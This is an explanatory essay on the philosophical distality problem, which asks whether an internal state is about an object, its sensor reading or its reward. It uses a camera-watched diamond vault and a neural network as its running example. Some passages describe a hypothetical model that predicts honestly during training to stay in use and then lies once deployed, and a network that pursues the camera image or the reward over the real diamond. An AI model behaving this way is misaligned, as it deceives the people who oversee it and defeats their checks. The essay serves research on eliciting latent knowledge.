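# Distal and proximal content: whether an internal state is about an object, its sensor reading or its reward

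## Object, sensor reading and internal state: the question and a running example

The distality problem, also called the problem of distal content, is to explain why an internal state of an organism or machine is about an object in the world and not about one of the nearer causes through which the object affects that state. When a person sees a chair across a room, light bounces off the chair, a pattern forms on each retina and a signal travels up the optic nerve to the brain. The resulting brain state correlates with the chair, but also with the light, the retinal pattern and the nerve signal, because the chair affects the brain only through them. Yet the person sees a solid thing some distance away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that otherwise nobody would try to walk over and sit on it.

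Philosophers call the chair distal because it is far from the internal state in the causal chain, and the retinal pattern proximal because it is close. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor largely developed the problem in its present form in the 1980s, while trying to explain in purely physical terms how a thought can be about anything. It has since come up in research on animal minds and artificial neural networks.

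### A diamond in a vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, describes a diamond in a vault filmed by cameras. A machine-learning model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to distinguish cases where the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it will only appear to stay, because someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake.

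A simpler version has one camera. Its image goes to a model, and an automatic monitor issues a reward whenever the image shows a diamond. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network processes an image, each unit takes on a number called its activation, and an "internal state" of such a system is a pattern of activations. Training adjusts the connection strengths over very many examples until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Here the measure is the reward, a number that the training process uses to make the preceding behaviour more or less likely.

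Suppose that after training one pattern of activations, R, reliably appears when the diamond is in the vault. The causes run like this:

```
diamond → light → pixels → internal state R
                     ↓
                  reward
```

In this simple set-up, the pixels cause both R and the reward, and neither of those causes the other. This shared cause is enough to keep them correlated, so R ordinarily occurs along with the diamond, the light, the pixels and the reward.

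Now a thief takes the diamond and feeds the network a recording of yesterday's footage. The pixels are the same as yesterday's, R appears, and the monitor issues the reward. Has the network made a mistake?

### When a state is mistaken

That depends on what R represents. A representation is a state that presents things as being a certain way, and its content is the way it presents them. The content determines when the state is correct. On a cold, sunny day, the belief that today is sunny is true and the belief that today is hot is false. A state misrepresents when things are not as it presents them. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never misrepresent would not be a representation.

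The replayed recording produces an error if R means "a diamond is present", but not if R means "the image shows a diamond", because the image does show one. The activations are identical under both interpretations, and so is everything the network does next. An engineer could therefore record every number in the network during the theft and still not know whether the network had made an error.

People have staged replays like this outside philosophy. Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and looped them for as long as the attack ran (Langner 2013, *To Kill a Centrifuge*). The control-room screens showed a plant working normally, and the alarm software received the same false values. The operators were plainly wrong, because their beliefs were about the centrifuges. Whether the alarm software was also wrong is open to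 argument. If one of its variables stood for the pressure in a centrifuge, that variable was wrong, but if it stood for the number on the input line, it was correct.

Asking the engineers is a fairly good way to settle the case of the alarm software. They wrote the variable and decided what it would stand for, much as people agreed that "%" means per cent. Philosophers call this derived meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts it with the meaning of thoughts, which seem to need no such agreement. Nobody decided what R stands for. It came out of training, and the developers may not know it exists, so any content it has must come from something other than such a decision.

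### The toad and the worm

Philosophers' standard example is the common toad, which turns towards small prey and snaps at it. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo Visual System*, studied this behaviour with black stripes moving across a white background. A stripe moving along its long axis (a "worm") attracts the toad, but the same stripe moving broadside (an "anti-worm") mostly does not. They varied the length of the stripes, counted how often 20 toads turned towards them, and compared the counts with the firing of single cells at several stages of the visual pathway. The firing of a class of midbrain cells labelled T5(2) matched the toads' behaviour best, with a correlation of 0.9 for both worms and anti-worms.

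Philosophers often call these cells worm detectors. The name is loose, because Ewert and his co-workers found cells that preferred the worm shape but none that responded to it alone. They concluded that T5(2) activity roughly tracks the probability that a stimulus belongs to the category prey.

A chain much like the one in the vault connects a real worm to the T5(2) cells. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* lists the links as a stream of photons, a worm-shaped impression on the retina, and a pattern of activity in the optic nerve. The retinal impression sets off the cells just as dependably as the worm does. Why, then, does their firing mean, as we would naturally say, that there's a worm, or something close to that, rather than that there's a worm-shaped impression on the retina?

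The choice affects how we describe the experiments. The apparatus contained stripes but no worms. If the cells' firing means "worm", the toads misrepresented their surroundings each time a stripe made the cells fire, but if it means "worm-shaped pattern on the retina", they made no mistake. Another experiment produces an error on either reading, because the toad has neither a worm in view nor a worm-shaped pattern on its retina. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that a weak current applied to the layer of the midbrain that holds these cells sets off prey-catching as if prey were in view. The equivalent in the vault would be a technician who writes R directly into the network's activations while the camera shows an empty plinth.

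### Why causation alone does not choose a link

On the simplest theory of content, which Fodor named the crude causal theory, a state means whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause a certain state in people, so the state means "cow". The theory is appealing because it relies only on causation, a respectable physical relation. Garson remarks that nobody accepts it, but its problems are still worth examining because more careful theories share one of them.

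In the vault, the diamond reliably causes R, and so do the light from the diamond and the pixels. If a state is about whatever reliably causes it, R is about all three. During the replay, R is then both mistaken, because there is no diamond, and correct, because the pixels are diamond-shaped. The theory gives no way to choose among these causes. Choosing the most reliable one would wrongly favor the pixels over the diamond, since replicas and recordings also cause R through the pixels. The theory excludes only the reward, which is an effect of the pixels and not a cause of R.

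The crude theory has a second fault, which is easily confused with the first. Joan usually forms the belief "there's a cat" when she sees a cat, but one evening she forms it when she sees a small fox. That should count as an error. On the crude theory, though, the fox is just another cause of the belief, so the belief means "cat or small fox" and Joan was right. In the same way, R would mean "diamond or recording of a diamond". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". It differs from the first problem because the fox and the cat are alternative objects at the same distance from Joan, whereas a cat and its retinal image are successive links in one causal chain. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober treat the two problems as separate and ask whether any theory that relies only on probabilities can solve both.

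Suppose that a state means whatever causes it under normal conditions, with good light, a short distance and nothing in the way. This rules out the fox, because Joan would not take a fox for a cat in those conditions. It does not settle which link in the causal chain the state is about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a dog and its retinal projection both still cause the state in good light. Normal conditions are the least helpful ones for solving this distality problem, because every link in the chain is present in them. The same entry reports no agreed way of separating the causes that fix content from those that don't.

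Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* illustrates an implausible consequence of accepting that all states are about proximal things. People recognise cows by their look, their moo and the smell of manure. If a horse of the right shape is dressed as a cow, with moos playing from a hidden loudspeaker and the smell added, people will take it for a cow. A sceptic could conclude that the human concept of a cow was only ever about looks, moos and smells. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, but it is not obvious where the sceptic's reasoning goes wrong.

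Buckner is mainly concerned with a dispute about chimpanzees. Some researchers hold that a chimpanzee can represent what a rival sees, while others reply that it may represent only the rival's line of gaze. A chimpanzee would have to judge what a rival sees from cues such as line of gaze, so the sceptics can reinterpret nearly any successful experiment in terms of those cues. Buckner argues that better experiments won't end the dispute until the two sides agree on what makes a state represent one thing and not another. That seems right, and it applies to R as well. Whenever R follows the diamond in a test, it also follows some pattern of pixels, so the result can't support either side without a theory of content.

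### Which link, and which property

Philosophers also disagree about which properties of the object the toad's brain represents. Karen Neander held that T5(2) firing means that there is a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis. Others say it means an edible snack, and still others a worm. All of these views hold that the firing represents something in front of the toad, not on its retina. Garson calls this disagreement the vertical problem and distinguishes it from the distality problem, which some writers call horizontal because the possible contents lie along the causal chain.

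In the vault, the vertical question is whether R means "diamond" or something less demanding, such as "glittering stone". It arises when a thief leaves a glass copy. The distality problem arises when the thief instead replays a recording. The table shows when R would be correct under each of four possible contents. R appears in every case.

| Situation | "A diamond is present" | "A glittering stone is present" | "The image shows a diamond" | "A reward is coming" |
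|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Glass copy in its place | mistaken | correct | correct | correct |
| Vault empty, recording replayed | mistaken | mistaken | correct | correct |
| Diamond in place, monitor switched off | correct | correct | correct | mistaken |

If R means "glittering stone", the network represents gems imprecisely, but R is still about what is in the vault. Only the recording distinguishes the two contents about stones from the one about the image, and only a fault in the monitor distinguishes the content about the image from the one about the reward. If training never includes such cases, all four contents are consistent with everything that has happened to the network.

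### Carrying information, representing and pursuing

Smoke in a forest means fire, and twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived twelve years. Meaning in this sense is carrying information, and it cannot be false. If there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Dretske called this relation indicating and defined it strictly. An event indicates a condition if the condition holds and has a probability of one given the event and certain background circumstances. Other writers require only that the two reliably occur together. In this looser sense, R carries information about the diamond, the light, the pixels and the reward all at once.Ding able to read the diamond's presence off a network's activations shows that they carry information about the diamond, but not which of the four the network represents, if any.

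Representing is narrower. It picks out some condition as the one that R presents as holding, and R can then be wrong about it.

Pursuing an outcome also differs from representing it. A system pursues an outcome if its choices steer towards that outcome and change as needed to reach it. Desires are satisfied or unsatisfied, rather than true or false as beliefs are, and knowing everything a system represents as true does not reveal what it pursues. Suppose the vault network has some control over the building and must choose between two options. One keeps the diamond safe but blacks out the camera, and the other lets the diamond be stolen but keeps a perfect picture on the screen. The network's choice is evidence about what it pursues. It might choose the picture while accurately representing that the diamond is gone. A system that loops old footage whenever a thief gets in would benefit from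 tracking the real diamond, so that it can start the loop at the right time.

The Alignment Research Center describes a similar split in a hypothetical model trained to predict video. The model has a good understanding of the world, but it chooses its outputs for their effect on the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because accuracy keeps it in use. Once deployed, it gives false predictions when those lead to more paperclips, even though nothing is wrong with what it represents. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses the related problem of how to get a model to report that someone has tampered with the camera when its internal states already reflect the tampering. Reward tampering, which is interference with the reward process itself, concerns what a system pursues.

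The difference matters to anyone guarding the vault. Suppose the thief's recording is running and the network raises no alarm. The network's goal may be to keep the diamond safe, and it may be in error about what is in the vault. A second camera at another angle could correct that error. But if the goal is to maintain the camera image of the diamond, a second camera only adds another image to maintain.

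## Why correlation alone favours the sensor reading

If we kept only the most reliable of R's causes, we would choose the pixels over the diamond. Yet neuroscientists often seem to choose causes in a similar way. They show an animal many stimuli, see which one makes a cell fire most strongly, and name the cell after it. The problem is not limited to replicas and recordings, because on one standard measure of correlation a farther cause in a chain can never score higher than a nearer one.

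### How information fades along the chain

D means that the diamond is in the vault, C means that the camera image shows a diamond, and R is, as before, the pattern of activations. Suppose the diamond is there 90% of the time. The image shows a diamond 99% of the time when the diamond is there and 20% of the time when it is gone, because thieves sometimes leave a copy or run a recording. R follows the image, with a 1% chance of error whether or not the image shows a diamond.

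Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty is

```
H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

R is present about 90.3% of the time, so the uncertainty about R is 0.46 bits. Learning what the image shows reduces this to 0.08 bits, while learning only whether the diamond is there reduces it to 0.20 bits on average. Mutual information is symmetrical, so these reductions also measure how much information R carries: 0.38 bits about the image and 0.26 bits about the diamond.

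| | Image shows a diamond | Diamond is in the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of R, given this | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Probability of this, given R | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Mutual information with R | 0.38 bits | 0.26 bits |

The image's lead in mutual information comes from a relation called screening off. C screens off D from R when, once we know C, D makes no further difference to the probability of R:

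```
P(R | C and D) = P(R | C)
P(R | not-C and D) = P(R | not-C)
```

Whenever the image shows a diamond, R appears with probability 0.99, whether the diamond is on its plinth or a thief is replaying yesterday's footage.

Now take the information that R carries about the image and the diamond together. We can add it up in either order:

```
I(R; C, D) = I(R; C) + I(R; D | C)
I(R; C, D) = I(R; D) + I(R; C | D)
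```

The term I(R; D | C) is what R adds about the diamond for someone who already knows what the image shows. Screening off makes it zero, which leaves

```
I(R; C) = I(R; D) + I(R; C | D)
```

The last term cannot be negative, so R carries at least as much information about the image as about the diamond. This is the data-processing inequality. In our case the last term is 0.12 bits, which is what R reveals about the image to someone who already knows whether the diamond is there. If the image were always right, the term would be zero and the two would tie. A better camera can bring the diamond level with its image but never put it ahead. (The proof assumes that the image is R's only link to the diamond, which a second sensor could change.)

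The same reasoning applies inside the network. Earlier layers of units lie between the pixels and R, so R carries at least as much information about them as about the pixels. R also carries more information about the reward than about the diamond. The reward follows the image exactly, so R carries 0.38 bits about it too.

These figures bear on what R represents only if we add a theory on which the best-correlated cause is the content.

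### Three theories of this kind

Eliasmith (2005), a theoretical neuroscientist, comes close to saying this. He holds that a neural state refers to the set of causes on which it has the highest statistical dependence across all stimulus conditions, as measured by mutual information. (He calls this set the state's referent and uses "content" for the properties that the state ascribes to it.) He requires the referent to be a cause to exclude coincidences, such as the Peace Tower clock in Ottawa striking twelve as he goes to lunch in Montreal. This requirement would also exclude the reward.

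The psychologist Marius Usher proposed a similar theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). On this theory, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, which need not include the object that caused it this time. A fox can therefore cause Joan to believe falsely that there is a cat. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats such errors as part of the normal working of a noisy brain. He also thinks that what a cell represents should depend on what it responds to now. He cites work by Freedman and colleagues on monkeys, in which some cells first responded to cats and then, after the task changed, to animals with long legs. On his theory, those cells now represent long-legged animals.

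Rupert (1999) proposes in *The Best Test Theory of Extension* that a person's mental symbol refers to the kind of thing with the highest success rate for that symbol. The success rate of horses for the symbol "horse" is how often she has thought "horse" when horses have caused her to think anything at all. That rate might be above 99%, even if horses cause only 5% of her "horse" thoughts and the rest come from conversation and reasoning. Only natural kinds, meaning kinds that are useful in the sciences, are candidates, so "horses and cows on dark nights" is excluded. Rupert intends the rule for simple symbols, probably ones that form early in life, before a person has intentions about what they should stand for.

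The vault's image scores higher than the diamond on Eliasmith's measure, 0.38 bits to 0.26. It also scores higher on any measure like Rupert's, 0.99 to 0.98, provided that images of diamonds count as candidates for what the state is about.

### Faces, and what to exclude

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, make the objection using the fusiform face area, a brain region that researchers usually take to represent faces. Suppose a network of cells there fires strongly when a face is in view, and that when it fires, a face is the thing most likely to be present. Cells in the thalamus, an earlier stage of the visual pathway, are also active whenever a face is in view, and the network's firing will normally correlate even more closely with their activity than with faces. If the best-correlated cause is the content, the face area represents activity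 in the thalamus, which hardly anyone believes. Artiga and Sebastián add that excluding brain states as possible contents would not be enough, because "face-looking thing" would still compete with "face".

Roche and Sober complain that this passage asserts the stronger correlation without arguing for it. Sebastián and Artiga, who wrote the passage, do argue for it in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* They consider someone watching a red object move. Separate brain states register the colour and the motion, and together they produce a state for the moving red object. This chain has the form that the data-processing inequality requires, so the final state carries at least as much information about the two earlier states as about the object.

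Correlation can still favour the sensor reading when one object produces many different images. Suppose the vault has three equally common light levels, the diamond gives a different pattern of pixels at each, and R appears for all three. R then carries only about 0.04 bits about whether any particular pattern is on the screen, well below its 0.26 bits about the diamond, but it carries 0.38 bits about whether *one of the three* is on the screen. Sebastián and Artiga likewise join the proximal states with "or" to answer the objection that one object produces many images. Such a list may seem an artificial thing to represent, but I(R; C) doesn't depend on how artificial C is, so that objection needs support from something besides correlation.

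Eliasmith concedes that a neural state probably has its highest dependence with another neural state, which would leave the brain representing only itself. He calls this "a rather artificial problem", because a theory of representation is supposed to relate a system to something outside it. His final version therefore excludes any cause that falls under the system's computational description, meaning the account of how its parts process signals. This rules out activity in the thalamus as what the face area represents.

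Artiga and Sebastián object that the exclusion still allows photons and face-looking things, which are outside the brain but more proximal than the face. It also rules out all other brain states, although people do seem to represent some of these, for instance when someone thinks that she is seeing red. Some theories of consciousness depend on such representations, and it would be odd for a definition to refute them. Artiga and Sebastián also suspect that the reasoning is circular, because we can't use computations to work out what states represent if we must already know what they represent to identify the computations. They acknowledge that this last objection rests on a disputed view of computation, and it seems the weakest.

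The objection that correlation alone lets in too much looks decisive for the vault. If we exclude the network's own layers, the pixels are the best-correlated cause. If we count the camera as part of the system and exclude the pixels too, the best-correlated cause is the light arriving at the lens. Wherever we draw the boundary, the same inequality makes the nearest cause outside it the best correlated.

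Rupert's restriction to natural kinds has a similar problem. His definition is broad enough to include photons and types of brain state, and Artiga and Sebastián point out that these would then compete with faces as candidates for what a state represents. A stricter definition would exclude them, but then his theory could not explain how people sometimes represent photons or brain states.

### Testing every simple theory at once

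Roche and Sober test whether some other way of using the probabilities would do better. They consider eight basic theories that use only a list of possible causes and the probabilities connecting them with the state R. In the table, X is a candidate for what R is about, and a rival is any other candidate.

| R is about X if and only if ... | Can solve the disjunction problem | Can solve the distality problem |
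|---|---|---|
| X is certain, given R | no | no |
| R is certain, given X | yes | no |
| R raises the probability of X (equivalently, X raises the probability of R; counted as two theories) | yes | no |
| X is more probable than any rival, given R | no | yes |
| R is more probable given X than given any rival | yes | no |
| R raises the probability of X by more than that of any rival | yes | no |
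| X raises the probability of R by more than any rival does | yes | no |

Roche and Sober set a low bar for saying that a theory "can solve" a problem. For the distality problem, they imagine a causal chain that runs from a farther cause to X, then to a nearer effect, and then to the state. Each link raises the probability of the later ones, and each middle link screens off the links before it from those after it. A theory passes if it selects X and rejects the farther cause and the nearer effect on at least one assignment of probabilities. For the disjunction problem, it must select X over both Y and "X or Y" on at least one assignment, where X and Y never occur together but each sometimes accompanies the state. The probabilities don't have to be realistic, so passing such a test proves little, but failing it is serious.

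None of the eight basic theories passes both tests, and neither does any combination made by joining their conditions with "and" or with "or". Two of the eight are equivalent, which leaves seven to combine and gives 120 combinations of each type, or 240 in all. An "and" theory that includes "X is more probable than any rival" has the same trouble with disjunctions as that condition does alone, and nearly all the other "and" theories include a condition that always favours the nearest cause. A candidate satisfies an "or" theory if it satisfies any one of its parts, so joining theories with "or" cannot rule out a bad candidate that one of them already allows.

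The count of 240 is slightly too high because it includes some duplicates. The last theory in the table subtracts P(R) from both sides of the comparison two rows above it, so those two theories also always agree, though Roche and Sober treat them as different. Removing the duplicates doesn't change the result.

The theories that start from the cause and ask how probable the state is fail for a simple reason. When the diamond is in the vault, the image shows it 99% of the time and misses it 1% of the time. The probability of R given the diamond is an average over those two cases:

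```
P(R | D) = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802
```

An average of 0.99 and 0.01 cannot exceed 0.99, the probability of R given the image. The same averaging explains why these theories handle disjunctions well. The probability of Joan's cat-belief given "a cat or a fox" lies between its probability given a cat and its probability given a fox. If a cat is more likely than a fox to produce the belief, "cat" is a better candidate for its content than "cat or fox". In Roche and Sober's example, the state has a probability of 1 given X, 0.15 given Y and 0.33 given "X or Y".

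### The theory that reaches past the sensor

One theory in the table, which selects the cause that is most probable given the state, can select the distal cause. With the numbers used so far, it selects the image, which has a probability of 0.999 given R, compared with 0.977 for the diamond. But suppose the camera and network stay the same and the diamond is missing only once in 10,000 times. When R appears, the image then fails to show a diamond about once in 9,700 times, while the diamond is missing only about once in 48,000. The diamond is now more probable than the image, so R is about the diamond according to this theory.

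This can happen because R sometimes appears by mistake when the image shows nothing. If the diamond is nearly always there, it is nearly always there on those occasions too. Roche and Sober's example works similarly. Given the state, X has a probability of 0.676, its cause (farther from the state) 0.637 and its effect (nearer the state) 0.632. The effect never occurs without X, which in the vault would mean that nobody ever fooled the camera.

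That seems a poor reason for R to be about the diamond. Only the frequency of theft has changed, not the network or the camera, and if thefts became more common, R would go back to being about images. Artiga and Sebastián raise a similar worry about predators that avoid both honeybees and droneflies, which are harmless insects that look like honeybees. The meaning of the predator's state should not depend on how many bees someone has killed.

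The theory also fails on disjunctions, whatever the probabilities. Given R, the probability of "a diamond or a recording of a diamond" is the probability of a diamond in the vault plus the probability of an empty vault with a recording playing. As long as recordings sometimes produce R, this sum is larger than the probability of a diamond alone. The theory therefore always favours the broader content, and R never counts as an error when a recording produces it.

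### Changing the measure

Roche and Sober consider three possible solutions. One is to weaken the theories so that each gives only a sufficient condition for content, or only a necessary one. A merely sufficient condition never rules anything out, so it solves neither problem. With merely necessary conditions, the theories pass and fail in the same cases as before.

Another option is to replace the comparisons of probability with the correlation coefficient, or with mutual information averaged over all the possibilities, as in the vault calculation. Both measures pick out the nearest cause whenever the chain has the form described. For mutual information, this follows from the data-processing inequality.

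The response they find promising uses a stranger measure. Square the probability of X given the state, subtract the square of X's ordinary probability, and choose the candidate with the highest score:

```
score(X) = P(X | R)² − P(X)²
```

In their chain example, X scores 0.393, the nearer effect 0.377 and the farther cause 0.277. In their disjunction example, X scores 0.123, while "X or Y" and Y both score below zero. So at least one purely probabilistic theory passes both tests. But in the vault as first described, that theory still selects the image, by 0.17 to 0.14.

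Roche and Sober don't think this is the right theory of content. They ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of cubing them, and they show that the measure fails a slightly harder test. In the example it passes, Y makes the state *less* likely than usual. The mistakes that philosophers worry about are the other way round, since a small fox at dusk makes a cat-belief more likely. Once X and Y both raise the probability of the state, the score for "X or Y" is the sum of their two scores plus

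```
2 × [P(X | R) × P(Y | R) − P(X) × P(Y)]
```

This extra term is then positive, so the disjunction always scores higher. The squared measure therefore succeeds only if we leave out the ordinary kind of error. Roche and Sober still see that success as a reason to keep looking, because they had examined only a small part of what probability theory offers.

Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding function to a probabilistic theory, as Dretske did in his later writings. A state might then have the function of representing a face even though it correlates better with something more proximal. They also see a risk for anyone who wants to keep a correlational theory and only add to it. If function can determine what a state represents even when the state correlates better with something else, correlation may explain little about content.

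## How a state's function or use can make it about the object

The selected function of a trait or mechanism is the effect that explains why evolution, learning or training kept it. The heart's function is to pump blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood and this helped their owners survive and have offspring. Those hearts also made a thumping sound, but the sound did nothing for survival, so it is not what a heart is for. Something can have a selected function and fail to perform it, even most of the time. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) points out that fertilising an egg is the function of sperm, even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

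Dretske used selected functions to explain error. In his strict sense, a state indicates a diamond only if there is one, so indication cannot be mistaken. But a state can have the *function* of indicating diamonds and still occur when there is none. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If R has the function of indicating a diamond, it is mistaken during the thief's replay, no matter how reliably recordings produce it. Theories that base content on functions are called teleosemantics.

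We assume for now that training can give R a function, as natural selection gave one to the heart. We still have to say which function R has.

### Selection for two things at once

Dretske found the difficulty himself. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Anyone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. If the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, the bacteria have made a fatal mistake. But the magnets could equally well have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and they did that perfectly. Dretske decided, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that this was not a clear case of error. The bacteria have only one way of finding the sediment, so whenever indicating the sediment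 helped their ancestors, indicating the field helped them too. (He went on to require that the animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing.)

The toad's T5(2) cells raise the same problem. The toads that got fed by responding to worms were the same toads that responded to worm-shaped patterns on the retina. Garson takes the mechanism to have both functions, and Karen Neander, whose theory he is discussing, accepts this. She writes that when something is selected for doing one thing by doing another, it is selected for doing both, in a passage Balthazar quotes in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*.

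### Neander's means and ends

Neander starts from how a state comes about. In her sense, a visual system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Collier's shorter version, in *Seeing Past Causes*, is that a state has the content F if its function is to have F as its cause.

A worm has many properties, and the cells respond to only some of them. Neander has a test for which ones, which Balthazar sets out. A passing object makes the cells fire in virtue of being D, and not in virtue of being Q, if it does make them fire and

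- it would still have done so had it been D but not Q;
- it would not have done so had it been Q but not D.

The cells respond to the worm's shape and direction of movement, not to whether it is food. A piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement sets them off, while food of the wrong shape does not. Neander therefore leaves food out of the content.

The test does not settle whether the content is distal or proximal, because it compares two properties of a single event. The worm's passing and the pattern on the retina are two events, and both cause the firing, each because of its own shape. Neander therefore adds that the farther cause is the content if selection favoured the response to the nearer cause as a means of responding to the farther one, and not the reverse. The toad responds to worms *by* responding to retinal patterns, not the reverse.

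Garson states the same proposal in terms of information, saying that the retinal pattern carries information about the worm but not the reverse. That would be false of mutual information, which is the same in both directions. Neander instead defines information causally, so that an effect carries information about its cause but not vice versa. This gives her a principled reason to prefer the farther of two causes, which theories of correlation did not have.

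Neander's account may assign content that is too distal. Peter Schulte, in an example that Garson retells, imagines an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolve to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. The redness carries information about the potassium and not the reverse, so on Neander's account the toad's state means that there is a potassium-rich snack. But Neander insists that such perceptual states represent surface properties, not hidden ones.

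Neander's test for "in virtue of" seems to show that the toad responds to an insect's redness rather than its potassium. An insect painted red would attract the toad even if it contained no potassium, and a potassium-rich insect that somehow stayed pale would not. But the same test favors the retinal image over the worm, because an image with no worm sets off the cells and a worm that leaves no image does not. Neander would need a reason to allow the comparison in the first case and forbid it in the second.

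Garson's view of the example suggests one. Redness and potassium both belong to the insect, so he counts the choice between them as a case of the vertical problem, which concerns the property the toad represents the object as having. He doesn't think it is a distality problem at all. If that is right, the potassium case does less damage than it first seems to. Neander's rule still gets the toad's state as far as the insect, and she needs something else to choose among the insect's properties. (Garson himself prefers Dretske's solution.)

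In the vault, the two ways of stating her rule can give different answers. On Garson's version, R is about the diamond, provided that responding to diamonds is among the network's functions, because the pixels carry information about the diamond and not the reverse. On the version about means and ends, the answer depends on why training kept the response to the pixels. A toad's response to retinal patterns was useful only as a way of responding to worms. The vault's monitor, however, issues a reward for the image itself, so responding to the pixels may not have been a means to responding to anything farther away. In that case, this version gives no reason to say that R is about the diamond rather than the pixels. To apply it, an engineer would need to know what each reward in training depended on.

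### What makes the behaviour succeed

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look instead at what a system does with a state. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up is useful only if an eagle is coming, so Papineau takes the call to mean that there is an eagle. He then supposes that the callers are so cautious that they mostly give this call in response to clouds and aeroplanes. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up saves a monkey only when an eagle is coming. A theory on which a signal means its most likely cause would wrongly imply that the call means a cloud or an aeroplane.

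Millikan calls the caller the producer of the signal and the monkey that hears it the consumer. Both can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements. Papineau's general rule has three steps:

```
1. The consumer responds to R with behaviour B.
2. The consumer's function is to achieve some end E.
3. R represents C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E.
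```

A thirsty monkey may set off for a stream that has dried up and come across a pool on the way. It found water by luck, so its success doesn't make its belief about the stream true. Millikan handles such cases by looking at how the systems that use such beliefs, which she calls consumers, succeeded on the past occasions that explain why they exist today.

This seems to make the frog's state about food rather than the image on its retina, since a tongue-strike succeeds when there is food in front of the frog, and a retinal image cannot feed it. But an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the content may include the image too. Food is no use to a frog that cannot detect it, and normally a frog detects food only if light from it forms an image on the retina. A full explanation of how frogs caught flies in the past would therefore mention the image.

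In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that we should take the state, here the firing of the frog's cells, as given and ask what else the strike needed in order to succeed. It needed food, but it didn't also need the image, which mattered only because it made the cells fire.

In the vault example, suppose the network sounds an alarm when R is absent and leaves it off when R is present, and that the alarm is there to call the guards if the diamond has gone. Once R has appeared, leaving the alarm off is right whenever the diamond is in place, whatever the image shows. If we know only that R has appeared and that the image shows a diamond, leaving it off is right 97.8% of the time, using the earlier figures for thefts and camera errors. Correlation favours the image because the image screens off the diamond from R, but use favours the diamond because, once R is present,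 the diamond screens off the image from success.

All of this depends on what the alarm is for. Suppose instead that its only function is to earn rewards, and that the monitor rewards the network for matching the alarm to the image. Leaving the alarm off then succeeds exactly when the image shows a diamond, so Papineau's rule makes R about the image. The frog's case is different because a retinal image can't feed it. An engineer therefore can't use the rule to determine what R represents until she knows which part of the system uses R and what that part is for.

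### Conditions too remote to perceive

Success usually depends on more than food. The fly must be free of disease, there must be no crow nearby ready to eat the frog, and there must be oxygen and gravity. If a state's content is whatever the behaviour needs to succeed, the frog's state could end up meaning "healthy food, with no crow nearby, in breathable air".

Oxygen and gravity are fairly easy to exclude because they are present whether or not the frog's cells fire, and Millikan's defenders can limit content to conditions that normally vary with the state. Crows and diseases are harder to exclude. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of tracking them only if something reaching the eye carried information about them, and nothing does. The reply is plausible, but it makes content depend again partly on how the state is produced, and the Stanford Encyclopedia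 of Philosophy leaves open whether it fits her original theory.

Papineau limits how distal content can be by asking what a mechanism is specifically for. A heart contributes to survival by pumping blood, and it still performs its function if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates. Likewise, a desire for water has performed its function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach makes the water useless. The state that guides drinking is therefore about water rather than whatever would keep the animal alive.

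Both limits still allow some remote contents. Paul Pietroski invented the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state B in response to red. They enjoy being in B, so each morning they climb the nearest hill towards the red of the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection keeps the mutation only because it has this effect. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf in that direction. Pietroski finds this absurd, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle.

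Millikan accepts the result. She asks how else a tortoise could think that there is food in some direction, since nutritional value is invisible and cannot cause a perceptual state. Neander sides with Pietroski, because the cells respond to red and not to the absence of predators. She adds that, according to mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface before anything hidden beneath it. Part of the dispute is about whether attributions of content are supposed to explain an animal's reasons for acting or the workings of its visual system, and the kimu example cannot settle this.

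Neither side says the state is about the pattern on the retina, though, so the dispute doesn't weaken the case against proximal content. It does matter to the vault's owner if the thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy. The alarm is there to protect the diamond, so leaving the alarm off after the swap is a failure. For Millikan and Papineau, R can therefore mean "diamond" and be mistaken, even if the copy and the original look identical on any camera. For Neander, R can mean no more than "glittering stone", which is true of the copy.

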